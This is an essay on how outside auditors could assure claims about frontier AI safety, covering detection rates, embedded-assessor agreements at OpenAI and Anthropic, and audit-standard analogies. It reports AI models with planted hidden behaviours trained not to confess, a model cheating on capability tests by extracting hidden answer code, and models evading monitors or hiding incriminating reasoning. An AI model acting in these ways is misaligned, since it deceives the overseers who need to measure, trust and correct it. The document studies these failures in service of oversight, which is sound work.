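Readers can choose their own starting probability, but somebody has to measure the detection rate, because it can't be worked out from a clean result. If the auditor reported the detection and false-alarm rates, the insurer and the regulator could each update their own starting probability.

In one of their sample conclusions for AAL-1, Brundage and colleagues have an auditor test a system for three weeks and report "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This conclusion would be much more useful if the auditor added how often three weeks of such testing had found that ability in models known to have it. Kaur calls such models positive controls, and says that AI labs routinely build them but that almost none report how often their tests find the ability in them.

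In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and 58% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded in about 87% of runs on the easiest group of models, but the tool gave little improvement on the hardest group.

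An auditor couldn't use any of these percentages as the detection rate for a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately used a simple agent built on a small model, and a well-funded team might do much better. But a flaw that arises by accident in a more capable model might be much harder to find than a planted one. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model.

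The results also varied with the type of flaw. With chat access alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from a separate automated auditing tool, those figures became 37 and 41. A single average would hide this variation, so an audit report should give a detection rate for each type of flaw. Even then, the rates would not cover flaws that nobody has thought to plant.

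Auditing has missed severe misalignment in at least one documented case. After the incidents in Claude's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment that severe. One miss doesn't establish a detection rate, but it is a good reason not to assume the rate is close to 100%.

Combining tests can help a great deal if they fail for different reasons. In the invented example, two independent sets of tests that each caught 60% of flaws would reduce the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 0.9% if both found none. If both sets missed the same flaws, perhaps because the model recognised both as tests, the second would add very little.

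Better tests can also provide more evidence than additional ones. Kaur gives a hypothetical attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. Matching that reduction could take about 4,400 ordinary test prompts when model failures are rare. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high attack success rate is therefore of little use to an auditor without the rate for acceptable models to compare it with.

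Some evaluators are more optimistic about current methods. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current systems game their tasks, they aren't doing so to pursue very long-term goals. Both could easily be right, but an auditor would still need to know the tests' error rates before signing an opinion that relied on them.

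### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

In June 2026, a routine measurement of what a model can do produced three very different results, even though this should be easier than finding hidden flaws. METR (2026) was trying to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

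Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

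If OpenAI had claimed that the model's time horizon was under 24 hours, an auditor would have had one estimate consistent with the claim and two that contradicted it. Choosing the scoring rule in advance would settle which figure to report, but it would not establish what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it without cheating. The auditor could sign a statement that METR had followed its usual method and obtained 11.3 hours. That would be an opinion on the procedure, and someone who read it as an opinion on the model's capability could be badly misled.

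METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. As in its reviews of Anthropic, METR reached a plausible conclusion by using evidence beyond the measurement itself. An auditor who wanted to rely on OpenAI's scores would first have to check them.

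METR also found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR might be more concerned if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle whether this has happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

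OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's next flagship model, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. OpenAI's other tests support its view that Astra behaves better, and its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. But without a measured detection rate for each model, an auditor couldn't say how much of the fall in flags came from better behaviour. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

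### What an auditor could sign today

Much of an AI system's safety depends on how the developer handles the model, not only on the model itself. OpenAI lists its internal safeguards for Astra: encrypted model files, tighter access controls, monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools, alerts to people who can stop that work, and an alignment evaluation that the model must pass before internal use. Each should leave records. An auditor could compare the date of the evaluation with the date of first internal use, look for work that ran without monitoring, and check how quickly someone responded to each alert.

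Sampling also supports much stronger conclusions here. If the developer has a complete list of the jobs it ran, the auditor can draw a random sample, which is representative by design. If all 300 jobs in such a sample had monitoring switched on, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all the jobs on the list lacked it. For many controls, a computer could check every record, making sampling unnecessary. The auditor could also measure detection directly, for instance by staging 100 harmless incidents without warning and counting how many triggered an alert and a response. An audit wouldn't change how a filter performs, although staff might do better if they suspected one.

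An auditor can also check incident records and governance, for example by tracing incidents from the first alert to the final decision, or by confirming that the board saw the risk report before it approved a release. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release gate, the checks a model must pass before launch. With clear criteria and reliable logs, an auditor could probably give reasonable assurance on claims like these.

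An insurer would learn from such an opinion that the promised safeguards existed and ran, and that the developer followed its own rules. This matters because ordinary carelessness can cause serious accidents. OpenAI writes that it tightened its controls on training and evaluations to address vulnerabilities that the Hugging Face incident revealed. An earlier audit of those controls might have found some of these vulnerabilities.

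The insurer would not learn whether the safeguards were strong enough. An auditor could truthfully report that monitoring ran on every job, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. A short incident log could mean that little went wrong or that nobody noticed. Complete board minutes don't show whether the board made a good decision. The auditor's sample would also miss any jobs the developer had left off its list.

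An auditor could include some technical findings in the report without claiming that the system is safe. The auditor could give reasonable assurance that the monitoring ran, and state separately how many staged attacks of each type it caught. An insurer could use those figures to compare developers or to set conditions for cover. To price a policy against catastrophe, the insurer would still have to estimate for itself how the safeguards would perform against an attacker or a model unlike any in the tests.

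## What access and independence does an auditor need before signing?

To check whether monitoring ran on every job, an auditor needs the complete list of jobs, and only the developer can supply it. The auditor also has to be free to report what the list shows. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each let outsiders start working inside the company. The terms of these arrangements can be compared with what an assurance standard would require.

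### How a restriction changes the opinion

Under ISAE 3000, evidence can be missing because of events outside anyone's control, such as a server fire, because of timing, as when the auditor arrives after a training run has ended, or because the developer refuses to provide it. Any of these can lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. A refusal also obliges the auditor to reconsider the risk of a wrong conclusion and whether to accept or continue the work.

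Whether a restriction on access matters depends on the developer's claim. If a developer gives an auditor everything about one training run and nothing about any other, there is no scope limitation on a claim about that run, but most of the evidence for a claim about "our models" is missing. A developer can therefore avoid a disclaimer by narrowing its claim. ISAE 3000 partly guards against this by requiring the engagement to have a rational purpose. The auditor considers what the developer has left out of the claim and why, and whether the developer is likely to misuse the auditor's name. An auditor could refuse to sign an opinion on one run if the developer seemed likely to advertise it as covering all its models.

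Unlike limits on access, limits on publication don't make an opinion less well founded, although they mean readers can't check the evidence. Nobody expects a financial auditor to publish a company's invoices. Redaction is a problem when it removes something readers need to understand the opinion, such as the claim, the criteria or the reason for a qualification. An auditor who found a five-week monitoring failure shouldn't sign a report whose only mention of it is "except for a confidential matter".

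### OpenAI's four pilots

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal material. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in the most detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of all four. Goodfire's terms are the vaguest, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright.

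| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by studying model internals | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of monitors may follow | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
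| Length | Four months, six people | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | No fee, in line with METR's general policy | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Approval of assessors | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI approves each person |
| Access to employees | Those OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Unclear | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
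| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unreleased models | Selected models and training checkpoints | Training runs | Checkpoints from the chosen run | At least one internal-only model, but no published results on it |
| Escalation | OpenAI's general dispute protocol | OpenAI's general dispute protocol | OpenAI's general dispute protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee |
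| Right to describe limits | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, including which requests OpenAI declined |

The right to describe limits is probably the most valuable of these terms for an auditor, who couldn't explain a scope limitation in the report without it. The right is also fairly new. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that made the agreement's terms confidential and required OpenAI's written approval before any publication. An assessor bound by those terms would have needed permission to say what it hadn't been allowed to see.

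Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that OpenAI's tests caught deception in released models but missed it in an internal one, the Safety and Security Committee would receive the full findings, but the public would learn only about the released models. An accountant could handle this by writing separate reports for the committee and the public, as long as the public one stated clearly that it excluded internal models. Even then, the accountant shouldn't sign if the missing finding would make the public report misleading. The exclusion is serious because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise during internal use, often long before release.

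As thezvi points out, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Yet OpenAI had asked for that kind of work two months earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted assessors to examine whether its teams had followed the conditions in its safety cases.

### What employees tell the assessor

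Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. (An "attestation" here is a company's confirmation of a fact, unlike the attestation engagements that accountants carry out.)

Suppose an engineer mentions that staff switched off a monitor for a weekend. The assessor can search the logs. If the logs confirm the story, the assessor can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If the logs are inconclusive, the assessor asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, the assessor can report the refusal but can't publish what the engineer said.

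This rule is defensible because the engineer might be mistaken or describing a plan that nobody carried out, and auditors also look for other evidence before relying on a conversation. But an auditor who couldn't confirm or rule out the story would still have to consider its effect on the opinion. Apollo's terms seem to allow for that, because they let Apollo explain how a refusal limits its conclusions. Readers still wouldn't know whether OpenAI had refused to confirm something trivial or a weekend without monitoring. The assessor could help by stating which conclusion the refusal affected and whether the effect could be material.

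The restrictions on whom assessors can talk to are harder to reconcile with audit practice. International standards for financial audits require managers to agree in advance to give the auditor unrestricted access to anyone in the company from whom the auditor decides it needs evidence. OpenAI, by contrast, chooses the people Apollo can speak to. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that formal conversations have to be on record.

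An employee with bad news might well keep quiet under these conditions, especially since OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, thezvi worries about a chilling effect. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Such interviews would fix much of the problem, although the assessor would still need to corroborate what people said.

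### The dispute over employee-like access

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics said the November agreements fell far short of that pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Even Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

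The three dismissed researchers see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and aren't hired for one specific job. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, he says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The researchers saw the process from inside, but their dismissal gives them a grievance against the company.

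OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its own researchers use.

Apollo, one of the assessors, joined the disagreement in early December. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That part is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and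 he objected to an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and to staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

The critics seem right about the pledge, because an outsider who can talk only to approved colleagues and can't read Slack doesn't have employee-like access in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's point about standards may explain why the pilots started small, but there were no standards when Altman made the pledge either.

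The access an auditor needs depends on what they are checking, and is sometimes less than an employee has. Someone checking that filters ran needs complete logs but few Slack messages, while someone investigating whether managers ignored warnings might need the messages most. METR took a similar view in October, writing that outsiders who run experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee "studying similar questions", as quoted by Mother Jones. For an auditor, the more serious problem is that OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. An auditor can still sign after a refusal, but only after judging independently what the missing evidence could have changed.

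### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic has come much closer to meeting its own pledge, at least with METR. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

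Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers, but that it says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The METR team keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

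Whether excluding the architecture amounts to a scope limitation depends on the claim. The exclusion would hardly matter to an opinion on whether monitoring ran, but it could matter a great deal to one on whether monitors would catch a model's bad intentions, because some architectures might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Those members could then judge whether the architecture affected the conclusion.

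An audit opinion could still be valid with redactions as heavy as those in METR's November review, but its criteria would need to be public. Readers who can't see the evidence should at least know what the auditor tested it against.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. The company is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
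- The second tier gives them more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.
- METR's tier, the third, adds employee-like access.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. Until it expands them, a reader can't tell whether a missing review means SecureBio hasn't finished or Anthropic has withheld approval.

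Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and decide whether to invite them back.

### Who pays, and what else ties them together

METR doesn't charge developers for its reviews and relies on funding from individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce also declined a fee for its OpenAI pilot. Other evaluators take payment. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 account that it offered all its outside assessors compensation, as money or credits for using its models, and that some declined. It added that no payment depended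 on the results.

A fee doesn't disqualify an auditor, since companies also pay for their own financial audits. The main danger is dependence on the client. A firm that earned half its income from OpenAI would have a strong reason to avoid issuing a disclaimer of opinion. Evaluators who work without pay avoid this pressure but may still depend on the developer for access. A nonprofit whose research needs unreleased models has a lot to lose if the developer doesn't invite it back.

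An auditor's other ties to the developer may affect its independence more than the fee does. Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve the models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is useful safety work, but Goodfire could hardly sign an independent opinion on models it had helped to debug. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned it down.

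Anthropic faces a similar problem with Faculty, which it has named as an evaluator. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. A Faculty employee who reported a serious weakness in those safeguards would be criticising a large investment by the parent company. Anthropic's own criteria call for evaluators with no stake in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it, and it isn't obvious that Faculty meets them.

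Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. They also propose a cooling-off period for people moving between developers and audit firms in either direction, so that an assessor would have less reason to write a lenient report in the hope of a job. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

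Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for an accommodating auditor and make reports easier to compare than OpenAI's four pilots. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, an insurer could commission the audit, or all developers could pay into a fund that appoints the auditors. This would change who pays the auditor and, probably more importantly, who chooses it. A fund's auditors would still need a law or contract giving them the right to see a developer's files. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would benefit from stronger rights for auditors, but developers would have an equally strong interest in weaker ones.

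The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set common terms with AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions. Transluce plans to use it in its final report to document the conditions of its pilot. An insurer could then see whether an evaluator lacked something it needed, and could more easily compare conditions between evaluators. AEF-1 also weakens OpenAI's argument that embedded evaluations have no standards, though it doesn't settle how much an embedded assessor should see. An evaluator can document its conditions against AEF-1 without meeting the standard, and even an evaluator with good conditions could lack evidence for a particular claim. An auditor would therefore still need ISAE 3000, or something like it, to decide which opinion to give.

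### What an auditor could sign under Apollo's terms

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion by OpenAI's models, meaning the undermining of controls on a model or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. Suppose an auditor took Apollo's place under ISAE 3000, and Meinke is right that the access covers only the reinforcement learning of one model.

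The first claim is the most promising. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed to provide relevant code, datasets, and reinforcement learning results, including rewards and available reasoning traces. With complete records and a precise definition, the auditor could check whether the model earned higher rewards when it bypassed a control. This could support an opinion on a single run: "In our opinion, the developer's statement that reinforcement learning run R did not reward bypassing the listed safety controls is, in all material respects, fairly stated." A claim about training in general would need evidence from the other stages and models, and without it the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion.

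For the second claim, the auditor could run tests on the checkpoints and report how many detected subversion, along with how often the same tests detected it in models trained to misbehave. The auditor would need a definition of "strong" before giving an opinion on the claim itself.

The third claim is about internal use, and training records contain little about that. OpenAI's description of the first stage, as quoted by thezvi, includes monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. The flagged cases would leave out any subversion attempt the monitors missed, so the auditor would need a random sample of all internal use. Without one, the auditor would have to write: "We do not express an opinion on whether models attempted subversion during internal use, because we could not examine activity that the developer's monitors had not flagged."

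For the fourth claim, the auditor could stage attempts at subversion and count how many the monitors caught. The detection rate for those attempts on that model wouldn't support the broader claim that such reasoning would be detectable, because a model might hide its reasoning in ways the auditor hadn't tried.

If Chen is right that Apollo can ask for more, the auditor should request the missing evidence in writing and list OpenAI's answers in the report. Readers would then know exactly what OpenAI had refused, which is still unclear from the public argument.

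According to Infobae, Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. An auditor who expected that at the start would have had to negotiate better access or a narrower claim, or else turn down the engagement. Apollo isn't bound by that rule, so it can do the work anyway and publish its reasons for not reaching a conclusion.

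## Can an auditor disclose unresolved safety uncertainties without withholding approval?

Apollo may have to end its pilot by reporting that it could not reach a conclusion. Auditors of company accounts also face questions that nobody can answer yet, but they can still sign a clean opinion if the company discloses them. An auditor of an AI developer could do the same. Suppose the developer of Model M writes in its risk report, "We do not know how often our filters miss a dangerous request, and the true figure could be high." If this accurately describes what the developer knows, the auditor can give a clean opinion on it. The same evidence would not support a clean opinion if the developer had written that the filters rarely miss anything.

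An auditor who signs such an opinion approves the report, not the model. The developer or a regulator still decides whether to release the model. But many readers will confuse the two kinds of approval, and some open questions are too large for disclosure alone to be enough.

### How financial auditors report an uncertain future

Suppose a company faces a lawsuit that could cost it half of what it owns. If the accounts describe the lawsuit properly, nothing in them is wrong, but an investor could easily overlook a note on page 90. The auditor can draw attention to the note by adding an emphasis of matter paragraph to the audit report. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 706 (Revised)* allows this for matters fundamental to readers' understanding of the accounts, and gives the outcome of exceptional litigation as an example. In the paragraph, the auditor must identify where the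 accounts describe the matter, refer only to information the company has disclosed, and state that the opinion is not modified. The auditor can't use the paragraph to supply something the company left out, or as a milder substitute for a qualified opinion.

Key audit matters are the issues that the auditor judges to have been most significant in the audit, chosen from those they raised with the board. In an audit of Model M's filters, matching two incomplete sets of logs might take months and become a key audit matter. If the developer withdrew its coding agent just before the auditor signed, the auditor might confirm this in five minutes, but it would belong in an emphasis of matter because readers would badly need to know about it. Where the rules on key audit matters apply, the auditor can't report a key audit matter as an emphasis of matter instead.

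The closest precedent for AI safety is "going concern", the assumption that a company will continue to operate for the foreseeable future. Companies normally prepare their accounts on this assumption, because a half-built factory may be worth little if the company is about to close. The IAASB (2025) revised its going-concern standard, ISA 570, after corporate failures raised questions about auditors' responsibilities. The new version applies to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

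*International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern*, reproduced by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2025), sets out how an auditor assesses whether a company can stay in business. The auditor first looks for events that may cast significant doubt on the company's survival, such as a large loan it can't repay, without considering managers' plans to deal with them. The auditor then asks whether those plans would probably be sufficient, whether they are feasible, and whether managers intend to carry them out and are able to. If the plans depend on money from the owner, the auditor also needs evidence that the owner is willing and able to provide it. Managers must look at least twelve months ahead from the date they approve the accounts. If the company might still fail despite the plans, there is a "material uncertainty".

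| What the auditor concludes | Opinion |
|---|---|
| No material uncertainty exists | Clean, with a statement that this is not a guarantee of survival |
| A material uncertainty exists and the accounts disclose it adequately | Clean, with a separate section headed "Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern" |
| A material uncertainty exists and the accounts do not disclose it adequately | Qualified or adverse |
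| The accounts wrongly assume that the company is a going concern | Adverse |

Two companies with the same chance of collapse can therefore receive opposite opinions, depending on what they tell their investors. This gives managers a good reason to be candid. But the rule works only because a company doesn't claim in its accounts that it will survive. If it discloses the risk of bankruptcy and goes bankrupt six months later, its accounts were still fair.

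A statement that "catastrophic risk is low" is different, because it makes a claim about what is uncertain. If the developer adds that its tests may not work, it discloses the uncertainty but still doesn't give the auditor evidence that the risk is low.

### Reactor designs with 82 open issues

Regulators sometimes accept a product while questions about it are still open, which is closer to approval in the everyday sense. In December 2011, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gave interim acceptance to the UK EPR, a reactor design from the French companies EDF and Areva, with 31 open issues, and to Westinghouse's AP1000 design, with 51. The process had a mid-2011 deadline, set mainly for national energy security. According to World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011), it became clear about halfway through that some technical issues would have to wait.

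The Office for Nuclear Regulation attached a list of unresolved issues to each interim acceptance. Its *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011) includes the lack of an adequate architecture for the control systems. Its *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000® Reactor* (2011) lists a new type of explosive valve and the safety case for internal fires, among others. The designers had submitted plans to resolve the issues, and the regulator believed that every issue could be resolved. The interim acceptances expired after ten years but set no separate date for each issue.

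Neither acceptance allowed construction. The regulator intended to refuse consent for safety-related construction around the reactor until the designer had resolved every issue. The open issues therefore exposed the public to no additional risk, and delays in resolving them mostly harmed the designer.

The designers resolved all 82 issues. Assessors agreed to close the last EPR issue on 7 December 2012, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Last issue with UK EPR reactor confirmed as closed* (2012). Westinghouse paused work on the AP1000 issues in 2011 and resumed in 2014, and the regulator closed the last one in March 2017. This record is less impressive than it looks because the regulator had listed only issues it judged "significant but resolvable".

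The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New Nuclear Reactors* (2017) describes how a question about the AP1000's emergency cooling led to physical tests and design changes. While checking whether major vessels met an engineering code, the regulator also found a possible breach that could have affected the safety of AP1000s already under construction abroad. The inspector responsible for each issue had to argue for closing it before a panel of managers, so the designer, Westinghouse, couldn't close issues itself. The final phase took almost 6,000 days of the regulator's staff time and cost Westinghouse about £11.5 million.

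Even after final acceptance, the AP1000's future operator still had to resolve 708 lesser findings that the regulator had recorded over the whole assessment. The regulator often left these to the operator because they depended on the site or on later design choices. For the EPR, it had tied such findings to 17 points in the construction schedule, but those points didn't match the operator's own milestones, so it let the AP1000's operator set the dates.

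### Drugs that patients take before the final trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious condition before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. Under "accelerated approval", the manufacturer must show that the drug has an effect that is reasonably likely to predict such a benefit, such as shrinking tumours. It must then run a confirmatory trial. Unlike the reactors, the drug goes on sale before the benefit is confirmed.

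*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 additional years of life by 2022. But that year, government inspectors found that the trials were still unfinished for 104 drugs and past their original completion dates for 35 of those.

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals from June 1992 to December 2024, treating each use of a drug separately. The FDA had converted 189 to full approval, 45 had been withdrawn, and 110 remained open, 87 of them less than about five years old. About 19% of the 234 approvals with an outcome had been withdrawn. The group campaigns for the pathway and regards these results as a success, but they also show that approvals based on promising evidence are sometimes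 withdrawn.

The FDA may also have lowered its standard for treating a question as resolved. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) reports on a study of 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. The FDA had converted 63% of them to full approval, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years. At least nine therefore received full approval without that proof. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* adds that 22% had been withdrawn and that trials for the other 15% were still running after a median of 6.3 years.

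Congress tightened the rules in late 2022. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way when it approves a drug, and can withdraw the drug faster. Manufacturers must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA wants to see a realistic completion date and patients already enrolling, partly because people have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug without it. A developer's safety team might face a similar problem after a release, when it has to work on the next model.

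Releasing an AI model resembles accelerated drug approval more than interim reactor acceptance, because people start using the model at once. But a patient who takes an unproven drug mostly bears the risk personally and may have few alternatives, whereas a pathogen that someone built with an AI model could harm people who never used the model. For catastrophic risks, the reactor rule of allowing no exposure until the developer has resolved the safety question seems better. It is harder to apply to AI, because a reactor design can't harm anyone before the reactor is built, but a trained model already exists before release and the developer's staff may be using it.

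### What readers do with a caveat

In accounting, the "expectation gap" is the difference between what people expect from an audit and what the opinion says. Many investors take a clean opinion as a sign that the company is healthy. Accounting Academy, a training provider, says the changes to ISA 570 should help narrow the gap. One change requires auditors to state, even when they find no material uncertainty, that their conclusion is not a guarantee.

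The gap could be wider for AI. A headline could easily reduce a clean opinion on a report that states "we do not know whether the risk is low" to "auditor clears Model M". In May 2026, METR agreed that the risk was very low but also concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate, and readers who remember only the agreement miss the more useful finding about the evidence.

Experts seem to notice caveats when they have money at stake. US health insurers often restrict access to drugs with accelerated approval because they doubt the benefits, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviews. But a caveat doesn't necessarily lower the seller's price. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug with such weak evidence that three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned over its approval. Patients, who know less than insurers, may be more likely to take approval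 as proof that a drug works. The FDA now requires the labels of drugs with accelerated approval to describe the uncertainty in the section on what the drug is for, where doctors are likely to see it.

Auditors' warnings can be useful predictors even when most of the companies they warn about survive. In a hypothetical example, auditors examine 1,000 struggling companies, of which 100 fail within a year. They issue going-concern warnings to 200 companies, including 60 of those that fail. Lenders would have had good reason to heed these warnings, because 30% of the warned companies failed, compared with 5% of the others. Still, 70% of the warned companies survived, and 40 companies failed without a warning. The failure rates would also need careful interpretation, because a warning can scare off lenders and so help cause the failure.

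Nobody can run this comparison for AI catastrophes, but auditors could record every open question they flag and whether the eventual answer changed the developer's claim. Researchers could also test whether readers use caveats and key audit matters. For example, they could give underwriters two versions of the same AI assurance report, one with a caveat and one without, and see whether the caveat changes the price they quote.

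The main argument for allowing clean opinions with caveats is that every frontier model has open safety questions. If any such question led to a disclaimer of opinion, an insurer couldn't distinguish a developer that had found and measured its model's weak points from one that had never looked for them. Developers would also have a reason not to write down their doubts.

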